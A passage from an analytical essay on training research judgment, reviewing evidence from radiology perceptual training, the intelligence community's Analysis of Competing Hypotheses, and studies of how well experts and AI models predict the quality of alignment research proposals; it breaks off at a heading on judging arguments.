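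The lesson was short and the students didn't always follow it, so more practice might have helped. But *Teaching systematic viewing to final year medical students* also found that systematic training worked no better than unsystematic training, and recommended spending more time on what diseases look like. Waite and colleagues, however, cite one trial in which physician assistants learned specific eye movements for chest X-rays and became better at finding nodules. Professional advice has changed little, and *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a guide to reading mammograms, still recommends a structured survey of the image before concentrating on the main finding.

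Kok and colleagues also mention that most radiologists say they use a fixed order, but eye-tracking studies failed to find one. The radiologists' own accounts were unreliable, like those of the chess players who thought they were looking for another checkmate. A mentor who tells students "I always check everything in order" may be teaching a method the mentor doesn't use.

Search instructions can improve detection when they suit the task. *The Effect of Teaching Search Strategies on Perceptual Performance* compared two ways of finding lung nodules in CT scans. In scanning, the reader searches one whole slice before moving to the next. In drilling, the reader keeps their eyes on one region while scrolling through the slices. Nineteen junior trainees first searched however they liked, then learned both methods in random order. They found an average of 16.3 nodules when drilling and 10.7 when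 scanning.

Drilling was not clearly better than the trainees' own way of searching, which found 15.3. False alarms fell from 12.5 to 7.3 with drilling, but some of that drop may have come from practice, because the trainees always searched their own way first. The clearest result is that a bad method did harm, so a teacher who recommends an untested way of reading data could make students worse at it.

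### Practice with the answers

Training can also use many examples with quick feedback. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* reports that trainee radiologists usually learn by rules instead, and seldom see many examples of one condition together or find out the right answer immediately.

Beginners can improve quickly with this kind of practice. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* summarises several earlier trials. Four days of practice on X-rays raised novices' accuracy by 10%, a single day on hip fractures raised it by about 20%, and 17 minutes on images of skin tissue raised medical students' by about 13%. In the paper's own experiment, 20 undergraduates learned to tell normal skin tissue from four kinds of diseased tissue. For each image, they chose a category and then saw the answer,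 with any diseased area highlighted. They continued until they could identify each category quickly three times in a row. Afterwards they could tell normal from diseased tissue in half a second with better than chance accuracy, and could often name the disease.

Some of the students' abilities were related to how well they had learned the normal images. The paper therefore suggests teaching people what normal looks like before showing them abnormalities. The experiment didn't test this order against others, but the suggestion fits Kundel and Nodine's theory.

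Raat and colleagues gave 15 novices even less help. Over nine sessions the novices classified mammograms and were told only whether each one was normal or abnormal, with no explanation or indication of where to look. Twelve improved, nine of them steadily enough for Raat and colleagues to call them "learners". The learners also got better at judging mammograms with no visible tumour from women who had cancer in the other breast or developed it later. Picking out the people who improved makes the training look more effective than it was for the whole group. More seriously, much of the improvement was gone a week later. Raat and colleagues connect this with findings that radiologists' gist depends on how many cases they read each year, not on how many years they have worked.

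People who are already skilled are harder to improve. Health Imaging's *Targeted training reduces certain radiologist errors when reading contrast-enhanced CT* describes a Mayo Clinic study in which 16 radiologists and 15 senior trainees spent about four hours learning to find cancer that had spread to the liver. For search training, they read up to 30 scans, then saw where they had looked and where the tumours were. For classification training, they rated up to 100 small image patches and compared their ratings with experts' ratings.

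Search errors fell from 11% to 8%. Classification errors, in which the reader sees a tumour but doesn't report it as suspicious, did not change, and neither did overall accuracy. The eight specialists in abdominal imaging showed no improvement. The study compared each person's results before and after the course, so taking the test again could explain part of the small gain. Improving classification may also take far more than 100 examples.

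A study of peripheral vision, described in EMJ's *Peripheral Vision Training Improves Radiology Accuracy and Speed*, seems more impressive. Participants practised with part of their vision blocked. After peripheral training, their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.0%, they found 79.5% of abnormalities instead of 69.0%, and they took about a quarter less time. This study also compared people only with themselves, over a short period, and one of its figures is puzzling. The share of reported abnormalities that were real rose from 66% to 83%, yet the study found no significant change in how well people recognised normal images. If the mix of images and the rate of false alarms had stayed the same, that share should have reached only about 69%. False alarms may have fallen by half without the drop being statistically significant, in which case the study was too small to measure them well.

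### Teaching people to notice things in data

None of these trials involved researchers reading experimental results. Practice on many labelled cases is the most promising idea to borrow. A mentor could collect a few hundred transcripts or training curves, some with a known fault, and show them one at a time. The student would say whether something was wrong before seeing the answer. The trials are good evidence that beginners would get better at recognising those faults, but much weaker evidence that experienced researchers would. Since the novices in Raat's study forgot so much in a week, short regular sessions are probably better than one long course.

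How often faults appear in the practice cases also matters. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which people detected about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did. A student who does well on a practice set where half the cases are faulty may miss many more faults in real data, where they are rare. Including many normal cases would make the practice more realistic and teach the student what normal looks like.

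Choosing a good question takes less effort than any course and may help more. Before opening a set of results, a researcher could list faults that have nothing to do with the hypothesis, such as duplicated data or a model that refuses to answer, and check for each. The researcher would then know what to look for, whereas the fixed orders and squares that failed to help Kok's students showed them where to look. Hults and colleagues suggest bringing in a second reviewer with different expectations, so a colleague who doesn't know what the experiment was meant to show might also catch something. No trial has tested either suggestion in research.

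A list can only contain problems that somebody has thought of. The radiologists who easily found the breast tumour had the words "breast mass" in front of them. Those who missed it knew they had a professional duty to report any serious finding, but knowing this didn't help them see the tumour. Emergent misalignment came to light when Betley asked an unplanned question, and reading the model's answers about code more carefully might never have revealed it.

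## Intelligence analysis: does a set procedure correct an expert's assumptions?

Intelligence analysts work out what a foreign government is doing from reports that are incomplete, ambiguous and sometimes deliberately misleading. An alignment researcher trying to explain why an AI model behaves strangely has a similar job. Both tend to start with a favourite explanation and can usually find plenty of evidence that fits it. Intelligence agencies have spent two decades training analysts to follow set procedures meant to correct this habit, and psychologists have tested the best-known one.

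### Heuer's case for stating assumptions

That procedure comes from Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on psychological research into how people judge incomplete information. Following Herbert Simon, Heuer thought the world is too complicated to reason about without a simplified mental model. He therefore thought it was impossible for analysts to clear their minds of preconceptions and just look at the facts, which they had long assumed was all they needed to do.

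One of Heuer's examples is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. An analyst may assume that a foreign government acts like a single rational person, that it is a collection of organisations, or that its policy results from struggles between officials. Each assumption directs the analyst to different evidence and can lead to a different conclusion.

In the opening chapter, *Thinking About Thinking* (CIA, 1999), Heuer credits mental models with helping analysts get their reports out on time. They work well until something fundamental changes, and then the people who know most about a subject have the most to unlearn. Before German reunification, generalist supervisors had to prod some specialists on Germany into accepting how much was changing. The chess specialists who dismissed a standard plan after it had started working again made the same kind of mistake.

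In *Keeping an Open Mind*, another chapter, Heuer blames most major intelligence failures on faulty analysis rather than a lack of information. Analysts often have the crucial reports but discount or misread them because the reports don't fit the prevailing mental model. In the closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer says analysts can make assumptions as long as they state them and check whether different ones would change the conclusion.

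Heuer recognised the difficulty that people are often unaware of how they reach their judgments, but hoped that practice and the right tools would help. The opening chapter compares analytical thinking to carpentry or driving, which people learn by doing, and recommends coaching for young analysts. Heuer also observed that some of the CIA's best analysts had developed their skills after failing early in their careers, but this is an anecdote and leaves out any analysts who failed early and didn't improve.

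### How the techniques became compulsory

For years, analysts could choose whether to use "structured analytic techniques", as agencies call these tools. In 2004 a US law made them mandatory in intelligence work, and Britain and other Western countries adopted similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, trace the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both of which people attributed partly to intelligence failures. A popular explanation for the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes, or to give it too much weight.

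Hardly anyone had tested the techniques. Agencies adopted them because they looked sensible and seemed better than nothing. A US government handbook from 2009 calls one of them, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), "highly effective" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence. Mandel and Dhami, who had worked with the people responsible for these methods, repeatedly encountered the attitude that analysts had nothing to lose by using them.

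### The eight steps

Heuer set out the procedure in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, with help from colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if the hypothesis were true but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
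4. Reconsider the wording of the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses provisionally by trying to disprove them. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, and not just the winner.
8. Say in advance which future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

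Heuer thought the third step was perhaps the most important, because it makes analysts notice which evidence is diagnostic, that is, which evidence favours some hypotheses over others. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Analysts who fill in a matrix often find that most of the evidence for their favourite hypothesis fits the others equally well.

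When emergent misalignment was discovered, for example, the model's low rating of its own alignment was much less diagnostic than its misaligned answer to a different question, because that answer was harder to explain as a quirk.

The second step is meant to catch deception. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. Heuer argued that ACH would have made analysts consider that India was hiding its preparations, and ask whether they could realistically expect to see any sign of them. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the question is a good one for a researcher to ask after finding no evidence that an AI model is concealing something.

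### Counting only the evidence against

The problem with ACH lies in its fifth step. Agencies teach analysts to rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Negatives only | All ratings |
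|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

B is more likely under the ACH rule because its score of −1 is closer to zero than A's score of −2. The four items that strongly support A do not affect the result.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that the two hypotheses started out equally likely, that the items are independent, and that each rating point doubles the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis is true. A's ratings total 6 and B's total 0, so the evidence favours A by 2⁶ to 1, or 64 to 1. The doubling is only an illustration, and a stronger meaning for −2 could reverse the result. The first four items favour A by 128 to 1 on this scale, so B would be the more likely hypothesis if the fifth item were more than 128 times as likely under B as under A.

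One black swan refutes the general claim that all swans are white, and Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH borrows this logic from the philosopher Karl Popper. But most intelligence questions concern particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can rarely settle those. A single experiment rarely settles a research question either, since the code may have a bug. The rule also favors vague hypotheses, because one that predicts nothing can never get a negative rating. B wins in the example largely because it has little to do with any of the evidence.

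Heuer himself calls the ranking rough and warns that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion. He advises analysts who disagree with their matrix to work out what they left out and add it. He also suggests that they could replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing each item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. With sensible starting probabilities and independent evidence, they could then combine the numbers using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, instead of counting minuses.

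The ratings themselves are also unreliable, because nobody has defined "consistent" or said how inconsistent an item must be to deserve −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. But they draw the line for −2 in different places, so B gets −6 from the first, −5 from the second and −3 from the third. By the ACH rule, the first should favour A, the second should call it a tie and the third should favour B. (The paper has the first and third the wrong way round, which is perhaps a sign of how confusing the scoring is.)

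Finally, ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any of the evidence came in.

### An explosion on a battleship

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an early and fairly realistic test of ACH. (The journal version appeared in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.) The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They had to explain a 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*, the cause of which nobody has conclusively established. The three possible causes they considered were a crewman ramming the gunpowder in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain.

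Each participant received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches of 15. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, and the later ones contained more evidence against those two than against static electricity. Twelve participants learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve rated the evidence only at the end. After each batch, all 24 participants divided 100 points among the three explanations.

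Participants did show confirmation bias. The more they believed an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next batch of evidence as supporting it (overall correlation .31). They mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings, but they gave more weight to evidence that favoured what they already believed. A researcher with this bias could honestly describe what each result showed and still combine the results wrongly.

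The correlation was .28 with ACH and .36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But among people who had never been analysts, it was .19 with ACH and .77 without. Among former and current analysts, it was .30 with ACH and .18 without, which is also not a clear difference. ACH may therefore help beginners and do nothing for professionals, who were less biased to begin with. Even the benefit for beginners is uncertain, though, because these subgroups contained only five or seven people each and the statistics treated nine pairs of ratings from each person as independent.

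Both groups also stuck with their early impressions. At the end, each still gave ramming the most points on average, although the experimenters had arranged the evidence to favour static electricity overall.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts, and two papers report it. The paper by Mandel and colleagues covers the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) covers their written working. Since both papers describe the same analysts, they count as one test.

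The researchers randomly chose half the analysts to take their half-day ACH course before the task and half to take it afterwards. In the task, everyone read about a man captured in an imaginary region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned twelve facts about him, such as the languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

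If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% probability that the man is Conda, 31% that he is Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. On the twelve clues alone, he would most likely be Acanda, narrowly ahead of Conda, but including the base rates, which are the sizes of the tribes, makes Acanda the least likely of the four.

| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
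| Chose the correct tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | .68 | .17 |
| Final answer matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH didn't help analysts find the right tribe, and both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Average error and the totals both favoured the analysts with no set method, but chance could explain either difference. The difference in the use of base rates is much clearer, and it is what one would expect from a procedure that never mentions them.

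Few of the trained analysts used ACH as designed. Their written working shows that only 5 of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as the rule requires, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. Those 19 probably reasoned better than they would have by following the rule. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 drew a matrix with hypotheses across the top unprompted. The two groups therefore worked more similarly than their labels imply, which would shrink any effect of the training, good or bad.

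ACH's one large benefit was that trained analysts were much better at judging which clues were useful, measured by how much each clue improved the chance of naming the right tribe. But within the trained group, people who judged usefulness well were hardly more accurate than those who didn't (a correlation of −.10 with error), whereas in the untrained group they made smaller errors (−.42). Mandel and colleagues hadn't expected this and want the finding replicated. They tentatively suggest that rating one row at a time makes people think about each piece of evidence but leaves them with a poor rule for combining the pieces.

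### Vaguer evidence

Real analysts rarely have exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested ACH with vaguer information in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether each of six people suspected of graffiti was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with official-looking grades for reliability and credibility.

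These cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured whether people's judgments were consistent. Some cases were mirror images of others, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so the probabilities should have swapped too. They were off by an average of 22 points among people using ACH and 18 among the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In both groups, people's final choices matched their own probabilities only about three-quarters of the time.

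Participants using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. Evidence from an informant they considered as likely to be wrong as right should have had no influence, but in their ratings they gave it about 30% as much weight as evidence they considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group, so ACH may not be the cause.

They also summarise two other experiments. Whitesmith's, published in 2019, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. The participants' judgments became less consistent and were no more accurate than those of a comparison group. The participants also tended to count two clues that always occurred together as two separate pieces of evidence. A researcher who runs five evaluations with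 nearly identical prompts could easily make the same mistake by counting the results as five separate pieces of evidence.

No trial so far has found that ACH makes experienced analysts more accurate. The closest is a small study from 1999, mentioned by Cheikes and colleagues, in which ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Mandel was involved in most of the recent work, so more studies from other groups would be useful, although Whitesmith's result agrees with that work.

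### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. An analyst might give the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, but they should add up to 100% because the man belongs to exactly one tribe. Taking 5 points off each gives the nearest set that adds up to 100%, which is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction reduced the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13.

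The researchers then averaged the first kind of corrected probability across all 50 analysts. This average had an error of 9 points, 61% lower than the original error.

Someone who ignored every clue and gave each tribe a 25% probability would have had an average error of about 13 points, far better than the typical analyst's raw answer and about as good as the corrected ones. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 23 points to 9 therefore requires no knowledge of the case. Mandel and colleagues also note that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a comparable amount.

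The remaining third seems to be real. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers together, the average got steadily better at ranking the four tribes, while averages of random numbers showed no such improvement. Each analyst apparently knew a little, and averaging cancelled some of the random error in their answers. But averaging can't cancel mistakes that everyone makes, such as trusting a flawed method that the whole team learned from the same papers.

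Most of the reduction in error came from the first few people. Adding a second analyst helped, as did adding a third, but each additional analyst after that made no clear difference. A research team could do this in a few minutes. Before discussing a surprising result, three people would separately write down how likely they think each explanation is, make their own numbers add up to 100%, and then average the three sets. They would also include "something else" as an option because real research questions, unlike the study's task with its complete list of tribes, don't come with every possible answer listed.

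Training people to reason about probability may also help. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study in which brief training raised, from 53% to 83%, the share of analysts whose choices always matched their own probability estimates.

### What can still be said for ACH

Defenders of ACH can object that these tasks were artificial. Real analysts don't get tables of exact percentages, and they don't have the truth serum that guaranteed a captive's honesty in the story of the four tribes. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one.

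That reply is only partly convincing. Heuer designed ACH to stop people from clinging to a favourite hypothesis, and participants had no reason to favour any of the four imaginary tribes. The battleship experiment is a better answer to the objection, because its participants did form early favourites from a large and messy body of evidence, and ACH didn't clearly help the experienced ones, though there were only twelve of them. The British analysts had an average of 14 months' experience, so the trials provide little evidence about veterans.

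Better judgment about which evidence is useful may also help researchers more than the analysts in the trial. The analysts could not collect more evidence, so knowing which clues mattered could help them only if they also combined the clues well. Researchers choose their next experiment, and they can save weeks of work if they can tell which experiment would distinguish between two explanations and which would produce a result that fits both. No trial has tested ACH on a task where people decide what evidence to collect next and are then scored on their conclusions.

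The trials also skipped the first step of ACH, generating hypotheses. The experimenters supplied them all, whether tribes, causes of an explosion or types of graffiti artist. Heuer warned that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and the breast tumour that most radiologists missed when they had no list of findings suggests that people can overlook something important if they haven't thought to consider it. Asking several colleagues for explanations before looking closely at any of them might be the most valuable part of ACH, but so far there is no evidence either way.

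Heuer's other main argument is that the matrix leaves an audit trail. If two people disagree, they can find the exact cell where their ratings differ and argue about that. A mentor could use this to see that a student gave too much weight to one experiment, and not only that the student reached a different conclusion. The trial with the British analysts gives some reason for caution, because nine of the 25 who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. In those cases the matrix would mislead a mentor about how the analyst reached the conclusion. Heuer would have told those analysts to go back and find what was missing from the matrix.

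Researchers can still keep the table as a record without using the scoring rule. For each explanation, they can write down how likely it seemed beforehand and how probable each result would be if it were true. Later they can compare the table with what turned out to be true and see which of their assumptions misled them. The analysts in these trials couldn't do this because each experiment ended soon after they gave their answers.

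## How much reliable feedback alignment research offers

Radiology teachers can check students' readings of scans against diagnoses confirmed by later tests, but no such test exists for a research idea that nobody has tried. The usual substitute is the opinion of experienced researchers, which is quick to collect and makes a good answer key if those researchers mostly agree and are mostly right.

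### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

While building TASTE, which they published in August 2026, Baig and colleagues measured how often such researchers agree. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, generated questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test never tried. It then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. After several rounds of filtering, the team had three proposals for each of 45 questions.

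Ten researchers from MATS, a fellowship programme, and Constellation, a research centre, judged the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them assessed the proposals for each question. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. They had about six minutes per proposal when working alone and four in discussion.

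To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the first researcher's discussion. People choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
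| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, the researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, barely more often than chance, and 49% of the time after it. Among only the most confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% (76 comparisons) to 68% (65 comparisons), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, but that compares all judgments before discussion with only the most confident ones after it.

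Discussion may have mainly helped people work out which of their judgments were solid. If some researchers lowered their confidence after hearing a good objection but kept the same preference, agreement would rise among the judgments still marked "strong" and stay the same overall, which is roughly what happened. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's, and agreement was only 57%. They conclude that discussion adds something averaging doesn't, but that something could be a better sense of how confident to be.

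After discussion, only 65 of the 353 comparisons involved a strong-confidence judgment, so even these researchers could give a fairly dependable answer less than a fifth of the time. A mentor who marks every choice a student makes as right or wrong is probably claiming to know far more than these researchers did.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing writing caused 6%, and uncertainty about how well a proposal answered its question caused 5%. The rest had other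 causes.

About a third of the disagreements were therefore ordinary slips that clearer writing, slower reading or a literature search might have prevented. Experiments could in principle settle many of the disagreements about facts, but not disagreements about how much novelty is worth. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether methods for bypassing an AI model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Their partner thought it lacked novelty. The two understood each other well but kept their original rankings.

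A mentor who disagrees with a student could first work out why. The mentor can correct a student who has missed a paper, but can only explain their own preference to one who cares less about novelty.

### How the benchmark reaches 77%

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues selected clear cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The proposals could come from different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

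Often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues picked a score for each proposal at random from researchers in the opposing pairs and checked which was higher. Leaving out ties, these scores agreed with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a stricter check, which used only the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

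The 77% agreement rate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the team dropped to limit each proposal to ten. Four proposals still appear in ten pairs each, and agreement on the 52 pairs without them is about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and three supplied 79. The selection also favours easy cases, so the benchmark can help students learn to tell a strong proposal from a weak one but offers little help with the close decisions people usually seek advice on.

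### From agreement to accuracy

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that individual judges are bad. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that two judges make mistakes independently, and that each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate is therefore

A = p² + (1 − p)²

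Solving this for p, and assuming that the judges do better than chance, gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement | Implied accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|
| 53% (all judgments, before discussion) | 62% |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% |
| 77% (benchmark pairs) | 87% |

These figures are encouraging but easy to overinterpret, because when agreement is near 50%, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated accuracy. With 370 comparisons, the true agreement before discussion could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 58%, so the judges' accuracy could be from 50% to 70%. The 49% agreement after discussion doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy, because judges who meet these assumptions would agree less than half the time only by chance.

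The formula also assumes that both judges are equally accurate, but Baig and colleagues compared confident researchers with others of any confidence. If those others were right only 62% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 62% of the time, which is less than the observed 68% and 77%. The most likely explanation is that these pairs were easier for everyone, so the accuracy estimates of 80% and 87% probably reflect easier questions more than better judges.

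The assumption that judges make independent mistakes is even more doubtful. Alignment researchers read the same papers and learn from the same mentors, so they may share the same blind spots. The instructions for TASTE even asked them for preferences that an experienced researcher "would agree with". Two judges who always choose the more novel proposal will always agree, whether or not novelty makes for better research. Something like this may have happened here. When Baig and colleagues had five AI models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel, the ratings correlated with the researchers' choices at .36 to .51, while the models' ratings of importance correlated with those choices at only .07 to .23. The more novel proposals may have been better, but we can't tell that from the researchers' agreement.

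How often judges agree doesn't show whether they are good or consistently bad. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, two judges who are each right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time, and so do two judges who are each right 20% of the time.

### AI models as judges

An AI model that predicted researchers' preferences well could give students unlimited practice. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 scored between 41% and 59%, all within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

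Many of the errors came from pairs of proposals written for the same question. The instructions said to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often based their choice on that. Fable 5 was right on 31% of these 18 pairs when it could see the question and on 47% when it couldn't. On the other 74 pairs, with the questions visible, it was right 69% of the time.

The researchers' figure of 77% isn't a fair comparison, because they had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not. Using any of these models in place of a mentor would still be unwise.

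### Predicting which idea will work

For some decisions, experiments provide a better answer key than opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting past an AI model's safety training. The right answer was the method that had done better on most of the source paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (the study of AI systems that work with text), and five of them judged the pairs in each of five topics, including alignment. Most had published on their topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair.

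A majority of the five experts chose correctly on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts using their results on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them gets about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that any of the experts were skilled at choosing correctly.

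The experts' votes matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Even five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide the majority. A match rate of 75.1% implies that any two experts agreed with each other between 55% and 63% of the time.

This lets us test the formula. Even at 55% agreement, it implies that each expert was right about 66% of the time, and that a majority of five such experts would be right about 78% of the time. The actual majority was right 49% of the time. With 45 pairs, bad luck can't plausibly explain the gap, so the experts must have shared some of their mistakes. Wen and colleagues report that people were often taken in by ideas with complicated mathematics that turned out not to work, which may be one cause of the shared mistakes.

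These were hard pairs, so experts might do better on typical ones. Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. The trained model was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time.

That is encouraging for training people because it suggests that descriptions of research ideas contain signs of which will work, and so that this decision meets Kahneman and Klein's condition that the environment be regular enough to learn from. No human expert has had feedback on 6,000 such comparisons. More practice material is also becoming available. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar dataset built from public leaderboards.

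Wen and colleagues checked that the trained model didn't simply favour newer ideas or famous labs, but they couldn't rule out that it relied on some other superficial feature. It was right on 63.6% of 33 unpublished comparisons, which it can't have seen before, but that could be luck. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it did no better than chance. They suspect that the reasoning, which the model had generated itself, was too poor to learn from. People may also struggle to learn from explanations that happened to accompany a correct guess.

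### What happens when people carry the ideas out

A method can beat its rival on a benchmark and still not be worth pursuing. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured something closer to overall quality. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas written by other experts or by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

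The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 and the correlation between an idea's ratings before and after someone carried it out.

| | Human ideas: before → after | Correlation | AI ideas: before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | .21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | .02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | .17 |
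| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | .16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −.09 |

The AI ideas looked better than the human ideas at first, but their scores fell much more once people had tried both. They ended up scoring slightly lower, although that difference could be chance.

The correlations matter more for training. For the effectiveness of human ideas, the correlation between early ratings and final scores was close to zero, even though the average rating hardly changed. A mentor who used the early ratings to choose among these ideas would have done about as well choosing at random.

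With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Each paper had only four or five reviews, and noise in the ratings would make the measured correlation weaker than the real one. Some papers may also have scored badly because people carried out the idea poorly. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so ratings might be more predictive in other areas.

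The reviewers' comments help explain why the ratings changed. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". After seeing the results, they noticed that the method hardly beat a simpler one, cost too much to run, or had not been compared with an obvious alternative. A student could avoid part of this mistake by separately estimating how likely an idea is to work and how much it would matter if it did.

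Si and colleagues did not have a perfect answer key either, because their final ratings were still opinions, but those opinions were about experiments that someone had run.

### Judging arguments

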